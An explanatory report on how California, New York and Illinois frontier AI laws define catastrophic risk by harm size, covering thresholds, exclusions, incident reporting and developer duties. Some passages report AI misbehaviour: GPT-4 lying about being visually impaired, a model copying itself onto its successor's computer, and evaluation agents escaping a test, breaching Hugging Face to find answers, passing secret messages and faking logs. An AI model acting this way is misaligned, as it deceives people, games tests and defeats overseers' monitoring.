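# How US frontier AI laws define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm

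## The three laws and the question they raise

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law for the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each law depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which it defines mainly by the size of the harm. The threshold in all three is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

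US laws on toxic substances require an agency to find a risk before it regulates a chemical. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, must find on evidence that workers face a "significant" risk before it sets a permanent health standard, a requirement the Supreme Court established in a 1980 case about benzene. The Environmental Protection Agency must find an "unreasonable" risk before it restricts a chemical under the Toxic Substances Control Act. Unlike these two laws, the AI laws specify a number of deaths and don't require any agency to make such a finding.

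### The laws in order of date

California enacted the first of the three laws, on its second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report to guide later legislation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, recounts this history. After the expert report came out in June 2025, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, rebuilt a pending bill around transparency, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The new law, SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026.

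New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. Her condition was that the legislature would then amend it, according to *The new frontier*, an analysis from IAPP, the privacy profession's trade association. The follow-up law, S8828, which New York calls a chapter amendment, repealed the article that the December text had added to the state's general business law and put a new article in its place, as New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

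It helps to check which version of the New York law a summary describes, because some still use figures from before the amendment. The earlier version set the figure at 100 people and applied only to models whose computing cost exceeded $100 million. The final act drops both numbers and says "more than fifty people". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client memo from the law firm Skadden, still attributed both earlier numbers to New York in July 2026, more than three months after the amendment. CSIS correctly reports that the number fell from 100 to 50 in the final text of SB 53 and that New York followed later. The common shorthand "50 deaths" is also slightly inaccurate, because serious injuries count towards the total.

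Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the act's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to the other two. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but two of its heavier duties do not apply until 1 January 2028. The first is to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, the document in which a large developer sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The second is to undergo a yearly independent audit of compliance, which neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires.

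At the start of December 2026, only California's law is in force, though New York's is due to follow soon. New York's registration portal is open, and large developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a trade news report.

No fourth state appears to have enacted the same definition. In October 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, listed California, New York and Illinois. *United States*, an overview by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes the same three and adds Connecticut, whose narrower law relies on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Connecticut may have borrowed some of the vocabulary, but its law works differently, so it is safer not to count it. Massachusetts and Michigan were discussing similar bills in June, and several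 proposals in Congress have yet to become law.

California may also legislate again. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). On 18 November the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). These are still proposals, and SB 53's definition remains unchanged for now.

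### Which models and companies the laws cover

The harm threshold does not decide who must obey these laws. Two other numbers do that.

The first is computing power. A frontier model is a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach that total. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material changes, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

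The second threshold is revenue. A developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and most of the duties fall on companies of that size. A smaller firm that trains a model above the computing threshold doesn't have to write a framework, but it must publish a short report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, a listed set of serious events.

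Few companies meet both tests, but the exact number is uncertain. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models that it estimated were trained with more than 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5). CSIS relied on Epoch AI's estimates and concluded that in practice only xAI and OpenAI would qualify as large frontier developers. That count looks too low, because outsiders can count only the models whose training compute they can estimate, and New York evidently expects at least Anthropic to register as well.

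Both numbers are proxies for danger, and their advantage is that a company can often work out whether the law will cover it before it trains a model. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can verify it. The required review does not include the definition of catastrophic risk.

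Proxies can miss dangerous models. Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones. In the findings at the start of SB 53, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and it left the matter to later legislation. Coverage therefore doesn't show whether a particular model is dangerous. A company can fall under all three laws with a model that everyone agrees is harmless, and it must still explain how it would know if the model were dangerous.

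### Risk, rules and proof

Comparing these laws with toxics law takes a few ideas that lawyers and risk analysts use every day and seldom stop to explain.

Risk has two parts, how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Analysts often multiply them to get an expected harm. A hypothetical chemical plant with a one in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 1,000 people has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year. A solvent that gives each of 1,000 workers a one in 10,000 chance each year of a fatal cancer has the same expected toll. But a law based on the size of a single incident would cover only the plant, because the solvent's victims fall ill one at a time. The harm threshold in the AI laws sets precise figures for severity, while for probability the definition has only the words "foreseeable and material".

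Courts normally require more evidence for an agency rule than for a statute. A legislature can impose a duty by voting for it. It usually gathers evidence first, but a court reviewing ordinary business regulation will not normally demand a factual record to justify the vote. An agency has only the powers that a statute gives it. When it writes a rule, it must explain how the facts meet the conditions in that statute, and a company that dislikes the rule can ask a court to set it aside for insufficient evidence. Most of the long fights over toxic substances have been challenges of this kind.

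Statutes often require an agency to establish some fact, called a threshold finding, before it may act. The standard example is OSHA's finding of "significant risk". The New York act contains a weak version, under which the state's new AI office may add reporting requirements to the extent that it "determines that doing so will facilitate safety and transparency". The office must judge whether the information would be useful, but it need not find that any model is dangerous. It also cannot change the figure of 50 people, since no agency can amend a statute by rule.

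The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose studies of a chemical conflict. If the agency carries the burden, the chemical stays on the market until somebody produces better studies. If the manufacturer carries it, as a drug company does when it seeks approval for a new medicine, the chemical stays off the market. Industries and regulators care so much about where a statute puts the burden because the same evidence can lead to opposite outcomes.

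How much proof it is reasonable to demand also depends on what the law imposes on the company. An information duty requires the company to test, publish or report. A substantive limit, such as an exposure limit for benzene or a ban on releasing a model, restricts the activity or product itself. The RAISE Act included such a limit when the legislature first passed it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote at the time that the act "would bar model releases that pose certain risks". The amendment removed that bar. The laws in all three states now consist largely of information duties, and the California legislature declared that the purpose of its law was "to create more transparency".

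In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and no official has to judge the model safe before accepting it. The duty to comply with one's own frontier AI framework is a stronger constraint, because a company that promises in its framework to withhold a dangerous model is legally bound to do so, although the company decides what to promise.

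OSHA needs strong evidence to impose an exposure limit, while California needed none to impose a reporting duty. Part of this gap between toxics law and the AI laws probably comes from the difference in stakes, since a mistaken limit can close a production line, while a mistaken reporting duty takes staff time and brings some unwelcome publicity. Probably only part of the gap comes from the decision to write the size of the disaster into the statute.

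The legislatures made very limited factual claims. SB 53's findings state only that "there is concern" that advanced systems "could have" capabilities that pose catastrophic risks, and New York's findings repeat the phrase. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has no findings. The bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, defended acting early. In a statement carried in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, she said the law puts safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs".

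Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a more demanding reading of the catastrophic risk standard, saying that it turns an abstract debate into "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". But a court needs evidence to evaluate a duty, and it is not obvious from the definition who would have to provide it or how much they would have to show. It could be the developer, the attorney general, an auditor, or perhaps an employee who has seen the test results. When a statute specifies the harm, does anyone still have to prove that the risk exists?

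## The definition, element by element

California's definition of catastrophic risk consists of one long sentence and three exclusions, in section 22757.11(c) of the state's Business and Professions Code. As the copy in AGORA's archive of AI legislation shows, the sentence sets five conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- It is a risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm.
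- The harm exceeds one of the two thresholds (50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of property lost or damaged).
- The harm arises from "a single incident".
- In that incident the model does one of three things. It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or it carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or it evades the control of its developer or user.

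The legislature defined "property" and "deploy", among other terms, but left "material", "serious injury", "single incident" and "cyberattack" undefined.

### How likely is a material risk?

A little notation helps here. Let N be the number of people who die or suffer serious injury in one incident of a listed kind, and let L be the property loss in dollars. A model then poses a catastrophic risk when

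P(N > 50 or L > 1,000,000,000) ≥ p

where P means probability and p is the lowest chance that counts. The legislature fixed the two numbers inside the brackets. For p it supplied only the words "foreseeable and material". It didn't specify a period either, and the period matters, because a one in 1,000 chance each year adds up to about one in 100 over ten years.

The word "foreseeable" probably narrows the definition little. In ordinary legal usage, an event is foreseeable if a reasonable person could have anticipated it, even if it was unlikely. The legislature named AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control in the act's findings, so a developer would struggle to argue that these risks were unforeseeable.

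The probability threshold therefore depends mostly on the word "material", which has several plausible meanings. If it means "more than trivial", the definition excludes only far-fetched scenarios. In securities law, by contrast, whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude, as the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about merger talks. Under a test like that, a small chance could be enough if the disaster were very large. A one in 10,000 chance of harming 60 people has an expected toll of 0.006 people, while the same chance of harming 100,000 people has an expected toll of 10. A court weighing both factors might call only the larger risk material, although both scenarios are above the harm threshold.

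Anthropic's paraphrase of the definition leaves out probability almost entirely. In a letter supporting the bill, the company described catastrophic risks as those that "could foreseeably and materially contribute to a mass casualty incident". The letter appears in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. "Materially" describes the model's share in causing the incident, so only "could" refers to the chance that the incident happens. The letter is weak evidence of what a court would decide, but it shows how easily a paraphrase can drop the probability condition.

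The drafters don't seem to have treated "material" as a precise term either. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and written for a hearing on 16 July, describes a draft that let developers leave out models that "do not pose material catastrophic risks". The word was redundant there, because the definition already limited catastrophic risks to material ones.

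Three business groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet) called the phrase "specific and substantial danger" in the bill's whistleblower provisions inherently subjective. The same complaint applies at least as well to "material". Large frontier developers will be the first to define that word in practice, because each must set its own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.

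### Contribution, casualties and property

"Materially contribute" is a fairly low bar for causation. Suppose a trained chemist with his own laboratory uses a model to fix a synthesis that keeps failing. Although he has done most of the work, the model has contributed materially if he would have failed without it. Correcting the spelling in his notes would not be a material contribution.

The contribution can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Deployment means making the model available to outsiders, so the other three terms extend the definition to models the developer never releases. Storage matters because thieves may steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Internal use matters because the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment", according to the committee's September analysis.

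One death and 50 serious injuries are enough to cross the casualty threshold, although the committee's synopsis refers to "more than 50 deaths". It is unclear which injuries count as serious. Elsewhere the act uses the terms "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury", so the absence of "bodily" or "physical" here might mean that severe psychological harm counts, but it could equally be loose drafting.

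Property can be tangible or intangible, so it includes data, software and trade secrets as well as buildings and machines. It is less clear whether lost income counts. The July draft counted damage to "rights in money or property", while the enacted text has "damage to, or loss of, property". A hospital that cancels a month of operations because its computers are down loses money, but lawyers could dispute whether it loses property. In a large cyberattack, that dispute could decide whether the total passes $1 billion.

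Under section 22757.16, a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to or loss of property. If an attack ruins $300 million of a company's equipment and cuts its stock-market value by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts as property damage under the act.

The casualty and property thresholds are alternatives, and harm of one kind can't make up for a shortfall in the other. An incident that seriously injures exactly 50 people and destroys exactly $1 billion of property meets neither. If the two thresholds represent equally bad outcomes, one casualty is equivalent to $20 million of property damage. In the July draft, which set the thresholds at 100 people and the same $1 billion, the equivalent was $10 million. The ratio is probably an accident of choosing round numbers, but anyone who defends the thresholds as a consistent measure of severity would have to explain why it doubled.

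### One incident and three pathways

The harm has to arise from a single incident, but it does not have to happen all at once. The release of a pathogen that kills people over several months should still count as one incident. It is less clear how to count incidents involving software. One self-spreading program that damages 10,000 companies looks like a single incident, but 10,000 separate break-ins by copies of the same model might be one incident or 10,000. The July draft had the phrase "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", under which the break-ins would probably have counted together if they had a common plan. By 5 September the drafters had shortened it to "single incident".

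The weapons pathway is the only one that expressly covers help to a human who stays in charge. The committee justified it by arguing that a search engine can direct somebody to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a pathogen. As evidence, its July analysis cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. The chatbots also produced protocols and pointed to DNA-synthesis companies that might not screen orders. The exercise shows that the students could get worrying information, but not that they could have made any of the pathogens.

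The committee's chemical example fits the definition less well. In 2022 researchers modified an AI drug-design system to search for toxic molecules, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. A specialised system like this is almost certainly not a foundation model, because it is not built for general use, so it would fall outside the definition however dangerous its output.

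The pathway for unsupervised conduct covers cyberattacks and also conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The drafters needed the quoted phrase because criminal law applies to people. This pathway may not cover accidents. If a frontier model running the controls of a chemical plant made a mistake and caused an explosion that killed 80 people, the mistake would probably not count as murder, which generally requires malice, and the model would not have evaded anybody's control. Yet in its findings, the legislature listed malfunctions as well as malicious uses among the sources of catastrophic risk.

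The pathway for evading control requires neither a crime nor a weapon. The committee's evidence for it comes from tests. In one, GPT-4 tried to hire a person online to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off websites, and claimed to be visually impaired when the person asked whether it was a bot. In another, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer intended for its successor. The committee acknowledged that these behaviours came from research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the risk. The definition doesn't specify how complete an escape must be or how long it must last. It also seems to require an act by the model, so it may not cover a thief who copies the weights and runs the model himself, even though the developer has lost control.

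### The exclusions

Information does not count if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. The exclusion fits the advice of the expert group Newsom commissioned after his veto, which urged policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that these models add to what older technologies already pose. A model that repeats a recipe from a library book adds no marginal risk. But if a model assembles and corrects a method scattered across 40 scientific papers, the result is presumably not available anywhere else in a similar form, and the exclusion shouldn't help the developer.

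The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which would include lawful military use of a model. It has no such exclusion for state agencies or foreign governments.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". It adds little, because the main sentence of the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure a developer whose model is one component of someone else's product. The committee's September analysis lists the exclusions for public information and federal activity, and the rule on equity, among the changes the drafters made to address opponents' concerns.

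### New York, Illinois and California's second version

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) has the same opening phrase, pathways and exclusions as SB 53, apart from trivial differences in wording such as spelling out "fifty". It puts the rule on equity in a separate section, 1423. Section 1427, which has no counterpart in SB 53, preserves a large developer's freedom to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. This does not change the definition, but it is the argument a developer would make if the state accused it of a material contribution.

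The Illinois text also matches clause for clause in the version of SB 315 that passed the state senate, as published by the Illinois General Assembly. Davis Wright Tremaine's alert includes fraud in its summary of the listed crimes, but the senate's version doesn't mention fraud separately. It lists theft, "including theft by false pretense", which is a kind of fraud. The firm was probably paraphrasing, but a later amendment could have added the word, and confirming this would require the final enrolled act. The Illinois definitions contain no sentence on equity, though the act may have one elsewhere, as California's and New York's do.

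The most substantial difference in wording is within California's law. SB 53 added a whistleblower chapter to the state's Labor Code, and section 1107 of that code repeats the definition with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". The employer must still be a frontier developer, but the model can be of any size. If a company has one model above the 10^26 threshold and a smaller general-purpose model, its frontier AI framework need not cover the smaller one, but an employee who reports a danger from that model may have legal protection against retaliation.

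That protection applies to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who discloses a danger, rather than a breach of the act, needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee therefore has to consider severity, materiality and substantial danger, and the act again sets no numerical threshold for probability. New York's law contains no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

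### How the drafters arrived at 50 people and $1 billion

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, set the threshold for critical harm at mass casualties, with no number specified, or $500 million in damage. In 2025, drafters in New York and California replaced "mass casualties" with a number and doubled the dollar threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that Hochul later signed on condition of changes, set critical harm at "one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion. SB 53, as it stood on 8 July 2025, set the threshold at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion.

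The amendments that accompanied the hearing on 16 July halved the casualty threshold to 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained its other major amendments at some length, including new audits, a revenue test and faster reporting of imminent threats, but it did not explain this one. The change appears only in the marked-up text, below a line introducing "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments".

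The committee's September analysis gives no reason for setting the thresholds at 50 people and $1 billion. Neither number appears in the findings of the California or New York legislature, and the Illinois act has no findings. The closest the committee came to a justification was its remark in July that the high threshold captured "only the most dire situations", but it was then describing a threshold of 100 people. A floor analysis or a sponsor's memo may give a fuller reason.

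The lower number broadened the definition, but other changes that summer narrowed it and may matter more. The early July draft covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", whether or not a human was in charge. The final text covers only cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. For other crimes, the July draft included any "serious or violent felony" and required "limited human intervention", which is easier to satisfy than a requirement of no meaningful intervention. The drafters also removed the separate term "dangerous capability", so the definition now covers what a model does in an incident rather than what it is able to do.

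The legislature also weakened its claim about the evidence. In the July draft of the findings, it said there was "growing evidence" that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks unless they were developed carefully. In the enacted findings, it replaced "growing evidence" with "concern".

New York's original text had a feature that no enacted definition has kept. If a human had used the model to inflict the harm, the harm would count against the developer only if three further conditions held:

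- The developer's activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing the harm about.
- The human's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

"Probable consequence" was the closest thing to a minimum probability in any of these 2025 texts. Misuse that was conceivable but unlikely would not have met that test. When New York adopted California's wording in 2026, it dropped all three conditions, along with a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The definition now accounts for the likelihood of misuse by a terrorist or a criminal only through the words "foreseeable and material".

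### Five cases

A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event, so a developer applies the definition before anything has happened. The cases below are therefore scenarios, and the question for each is whether a foreseeable and material chance of it happening would count as a catastrophic risk.

A chemical weapon that seriously injures 60 people but kills nobody counts if the model gave expert-level help that contributed materially, even if a human built and released the weapon. The injuries must be serious, however. If ten of the 60 people had only minor injuries, the total would be 50, which is one too few.

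**A model carries out a cyberattack without supervision and causes $1.2 billion in losses.** This counts if the losses are property losses. Suppose $700 million is destroyed equipment and data, and $500 million is income the victims failed to earn while their systems were down. If a court decided that lost income isn't property, only the $700 million would count, which is well below the threshold.

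**If a human directs the same attack**, it falls outside the definition, even though the losses are the same, as long as the human's direction is meaningful and the model has not evaded control. An attacker who picks the targets and approves each step clearly provides meaningful oversight. It is much less certain that he does if he types one instruction and goes away for a week. The committee's account of cyber risk describes state-sponsored groups using AI to attack power grids, and much of that activity could fall outside the final wording because people would be directing it.

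**An attack that kills 40 people in one event** does not count on those facts alone. But 11 serious injuries among the survivors would bring the total to 51, and an attack that kills 40 people may well injure that many. A developer also has to consider a range of possible tolls. Suppose 40 is the most likely figure, but there is a one in five chance that the event would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The chance of crossing the threshold is then a fifth of the chance of the event, and the developer has to decide whether that smaller chance is material.

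**A model contributes to 1,000 deaths in unrelated incidents, none of which harms more than 50 people.** This falls outside the definition, although the total is about 20 times the casualty threshold, because nothing in the definition allows a developer or a court to add the incidents together.

The answers would have differed under the earlier texts, as the table shows. The table assumes that every injury is serious, that all the financial loss counts as property loss, and that the event with 40 deaths has no other seriously injured victims.

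| Scenario | Enacted definition | SB 53 on 8 July 2025 | RAISE Act as first passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon injures 60 | Yes | No | No |
| Unsupervised cyberattack, $1.2 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the conduct would be a listed type of crime |
| Same attack under human direction | No | Yes | No |
| 40 deaths in one event | No | No | No |
| 1,000 deaths in unrelated incidents | No | No | Possibly |

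The last entry is "possibly" because New York's original definition did not require the harm to come from a single incident. It covered 100 or more deaths or serious injuries "caused or materially enabled" by a developer's use, storage or release of a model. The harm still had to involve a listed type of weapon or crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention, so a thousand deaths from bad medical advice would probably not have qualified under that definition either.

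### Diffuse and cumulative harm

The last case leads to the main objection to defining catastrophe this way. The definition leaves out harm that is spread across many victims and long periods, even when the total is enormous, and much of the harm that people attribute to AI is of this kind. Job losses, biased decisions and invasions of privacy do not arise from one incident. Neither would the gradual loss of a shared sense of what is true. The committee illustrated that danger with a passage from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who feared that people's beliefs might come to depend on which AI systems they used most. This could happen without any of the listed crimes, and the casualties would be hard to identify.

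The committee's September analysis of the evidence strengthens the objection. The committee noted that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations, lost jobs and several other harms had already had real-world effects. It described widespread harm from malicious actors or loss of control as less established and still a matter of scientific debate. The drafters nevertheless built the definition around these less established harms and left out most of the others.

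The September analysis contains no direct reply, but its discussion of scope contains a partial one in the working group's advice to focus on what frontier models add to existing risks. The committee argued that the listed pathways involve capabilities that previously required expert knowledge. It also described the bill as narrow and "very light-touch", which suggests that its supporters never meant it to cover everything AI might do. The act's duties add to those in other statutes, so a company that complies with SB 53 can still face claims over discrimination, privacy or a defective product.

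The marginal risk argument is a reasonable defence against the charge that a frontier AI law should cover bias in hiring, where other laws already apply. It works less well for large-scale persuasion or fraud. The committee itself reported studies in which chatbots were more persuasive than humans, so the added risk there may be considerable. The argument also does not justify counting only harm from a single incident.

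The single-incident rule also has a practical argument in its favor, though the committee did not make it. Before releasing a model, a developer can test whether it can help someone make a nerve agent or break into a network unaided, but can't easily test whether it will contribute to a thousand scattered deaths over five years. Restoring "scheme, or course of conduct" would cover coordinated campaigns, such as a wave of thefts by copies of one model, but not unrelated deaths. To include those, the drafters would have to choose a counting period and a method for deciding which deaths the model had contributed to.

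## Who assesses the risk and who must prove what

A large frontier developer is the first to apply the definition of catastrophic risk, and it may be the only one to do so unless something goes wrong. The three legislatures required each of these companies to decide how it will recognise a catastrophic risk, test its own models for one and publish a summary of the results. They did not require any state body to check whether the company's conclusions are correct.

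### What the developer does

When a company in California finishes training a new model, it must already have published a frontier AI framework describing the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company tests the model against those thresholds. If the model crosses one, the company applies the safeguards its framework prescribes, and it reviews the results before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. By the day of release, it must publish a transparency report that summarises the assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

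The company has a great deal of freedom at each step. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including the security of model weights and the use of third-party assessors, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the bill did "not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and developers had to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. New York's wording is slightly stricter, requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic (New York State Senate, 2026).

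A company can also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The statute doesn't clearly require publication before the company acts on the change, so a company might loosen a threshold, release a model under the new rule and publish the revision a few weeks later. Anyone trying to show a breach would first have to establish which version applied on the day of release.

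The laws have a separate rule for models that a company uses only in-house. A large frontier developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use, normally every three months. In California, the summaries go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential channel described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A company there can choose a different "reasonable schedule" and only has to notify the office, while in New York and Illinois the state has to agree to the schedule. All three laws exempt the summaries from public records requests, so outsiders will not see them.

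Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send. SB 53 does not require it to review the internal-use summaries, or give it the power to demand the underlying test data. From 1 January 2027, the office must also publish a yearly report of anonymised and aggregated information on incidents. New York's first such report is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may find it hard to anonymise an incident and still describe it usefully.

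None of the three laws caps the catastrophic risk a model may pose, and none lets an official stop a release because the risk is too high. Even the Illinois act, the most demanding of the three, bars deployment only for a missing disclosure statement or an unpaid fee, according to the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly. A company could conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, say so in its transparency report and release the model anyway, provided its own framework allowed this. It might still face a lawsuit under another law, because all three statutes leave other legal duties in place.

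### From 50 casualties to a capability threshold

Testers measure whether a language model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure or break into a practice network, but no test produces a number of deaths. To judge from those results whether the model could contribute to an incident that harms more than 50 people, the company has to make assumptions about the people who might use it.

A simple version of the calculation shows where the assumptions enter. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts at a mass-casualty attack each year by people who would use the model. Let s₀ be the chance that an attempt harms more than 50 people without the model's help, and s₁ the chance with it. The extra risk from the model is then

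added risk per year = *a* × (s₁ − s₀)

If there is one attempt every ten years and the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%, the added risk is 0.1 × 0.02, or one in 500 a year. With one attempt every year, the added risk is one in 50. A developer can learn something about the two success rates by testing the model, but almost nothing about the number of attempts, so two companies with identical test results could reach estimates ten times apart. The statutes give no figure for a "material" risk, so neither company could look up whether its estimate met that standard.

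Developers have avoided the calculation by writing thresholds as descriptions of what a model can do. One threshold in the policy Anthropic had in mid-2025 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The threshold included no casualty figure. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 did include figures, defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. But its "High" level for biology was also a capability, roughly the ability to give a novice meaningful help with a known threat.

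Both documents predate SB 53, so they show how the companies approached the problem before any law required them to. They may not match the companies' current promises, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI has been rewriting its rules since the summer. OpenAI's figures were at least 40 times the statutory threshold for casualties and 200 times the threshold for property damage. A capability threshold might hide this difference, because a model that can guide a novice to a working weapon could contribute to 60 casualties or 6,000. The difference would matter more for cyberattacks, since one that caused $2 billion in damage would exceed the legal threshold but fall far below OpenAI's.

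The attorney general can sue over a document that isn't "compliant". If a framework set its threshold too high, for example by considering only disasters with thousands of victims, it would arguably fail to address catastrophic risk as the legislature defined it. A framework that used the statutory figures but set a lenient test for reaching them would be much harder to challenge.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

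If something goes wrong, a developer may have to tell the state. All three laws list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Tampering or theft: someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
- Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
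- Deception: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Tampering and loss of control become reportable once one person is injured. Catastrophic harm presumably has to exceed the harm threshold, since the definition doesn't cover an attack that injures 30 people. Deception is the only type of incident that is reportable before anyone has been hurt.

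This list leaves out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's most capable model and nobody was injured, the developer would not have to report the theft to Cal OES as a critical safety incident. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 has a broader definition that also covers thefts causing property damage, but that definition helps determine which employees are protected and doesn't create a duty to report.

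In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline with a long internal inquiry. In all three states, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

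The 24-hour rule applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. In most cases that means somebody has died or been hurt, so a warning under the rule can protect only people who might be harmed later. If a model had escaped its developer's control and was about to injure someone, the rule would apply before the injury only if the model's behaviour also met the test for deception.

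### The Hugging Face intrusion

The first prominent test of these categories came in July 2026. OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking ability when AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation.

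OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the intrusion, but the state's view is that SB 53 did not require the company to report it. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

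This is easy to accept for three of the four categories. No reports of the intrusion mention a death or injury, and nothing suggests property losses near $1 billion. The deception category is less clear. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research group METR, reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting the developer's monitoring.

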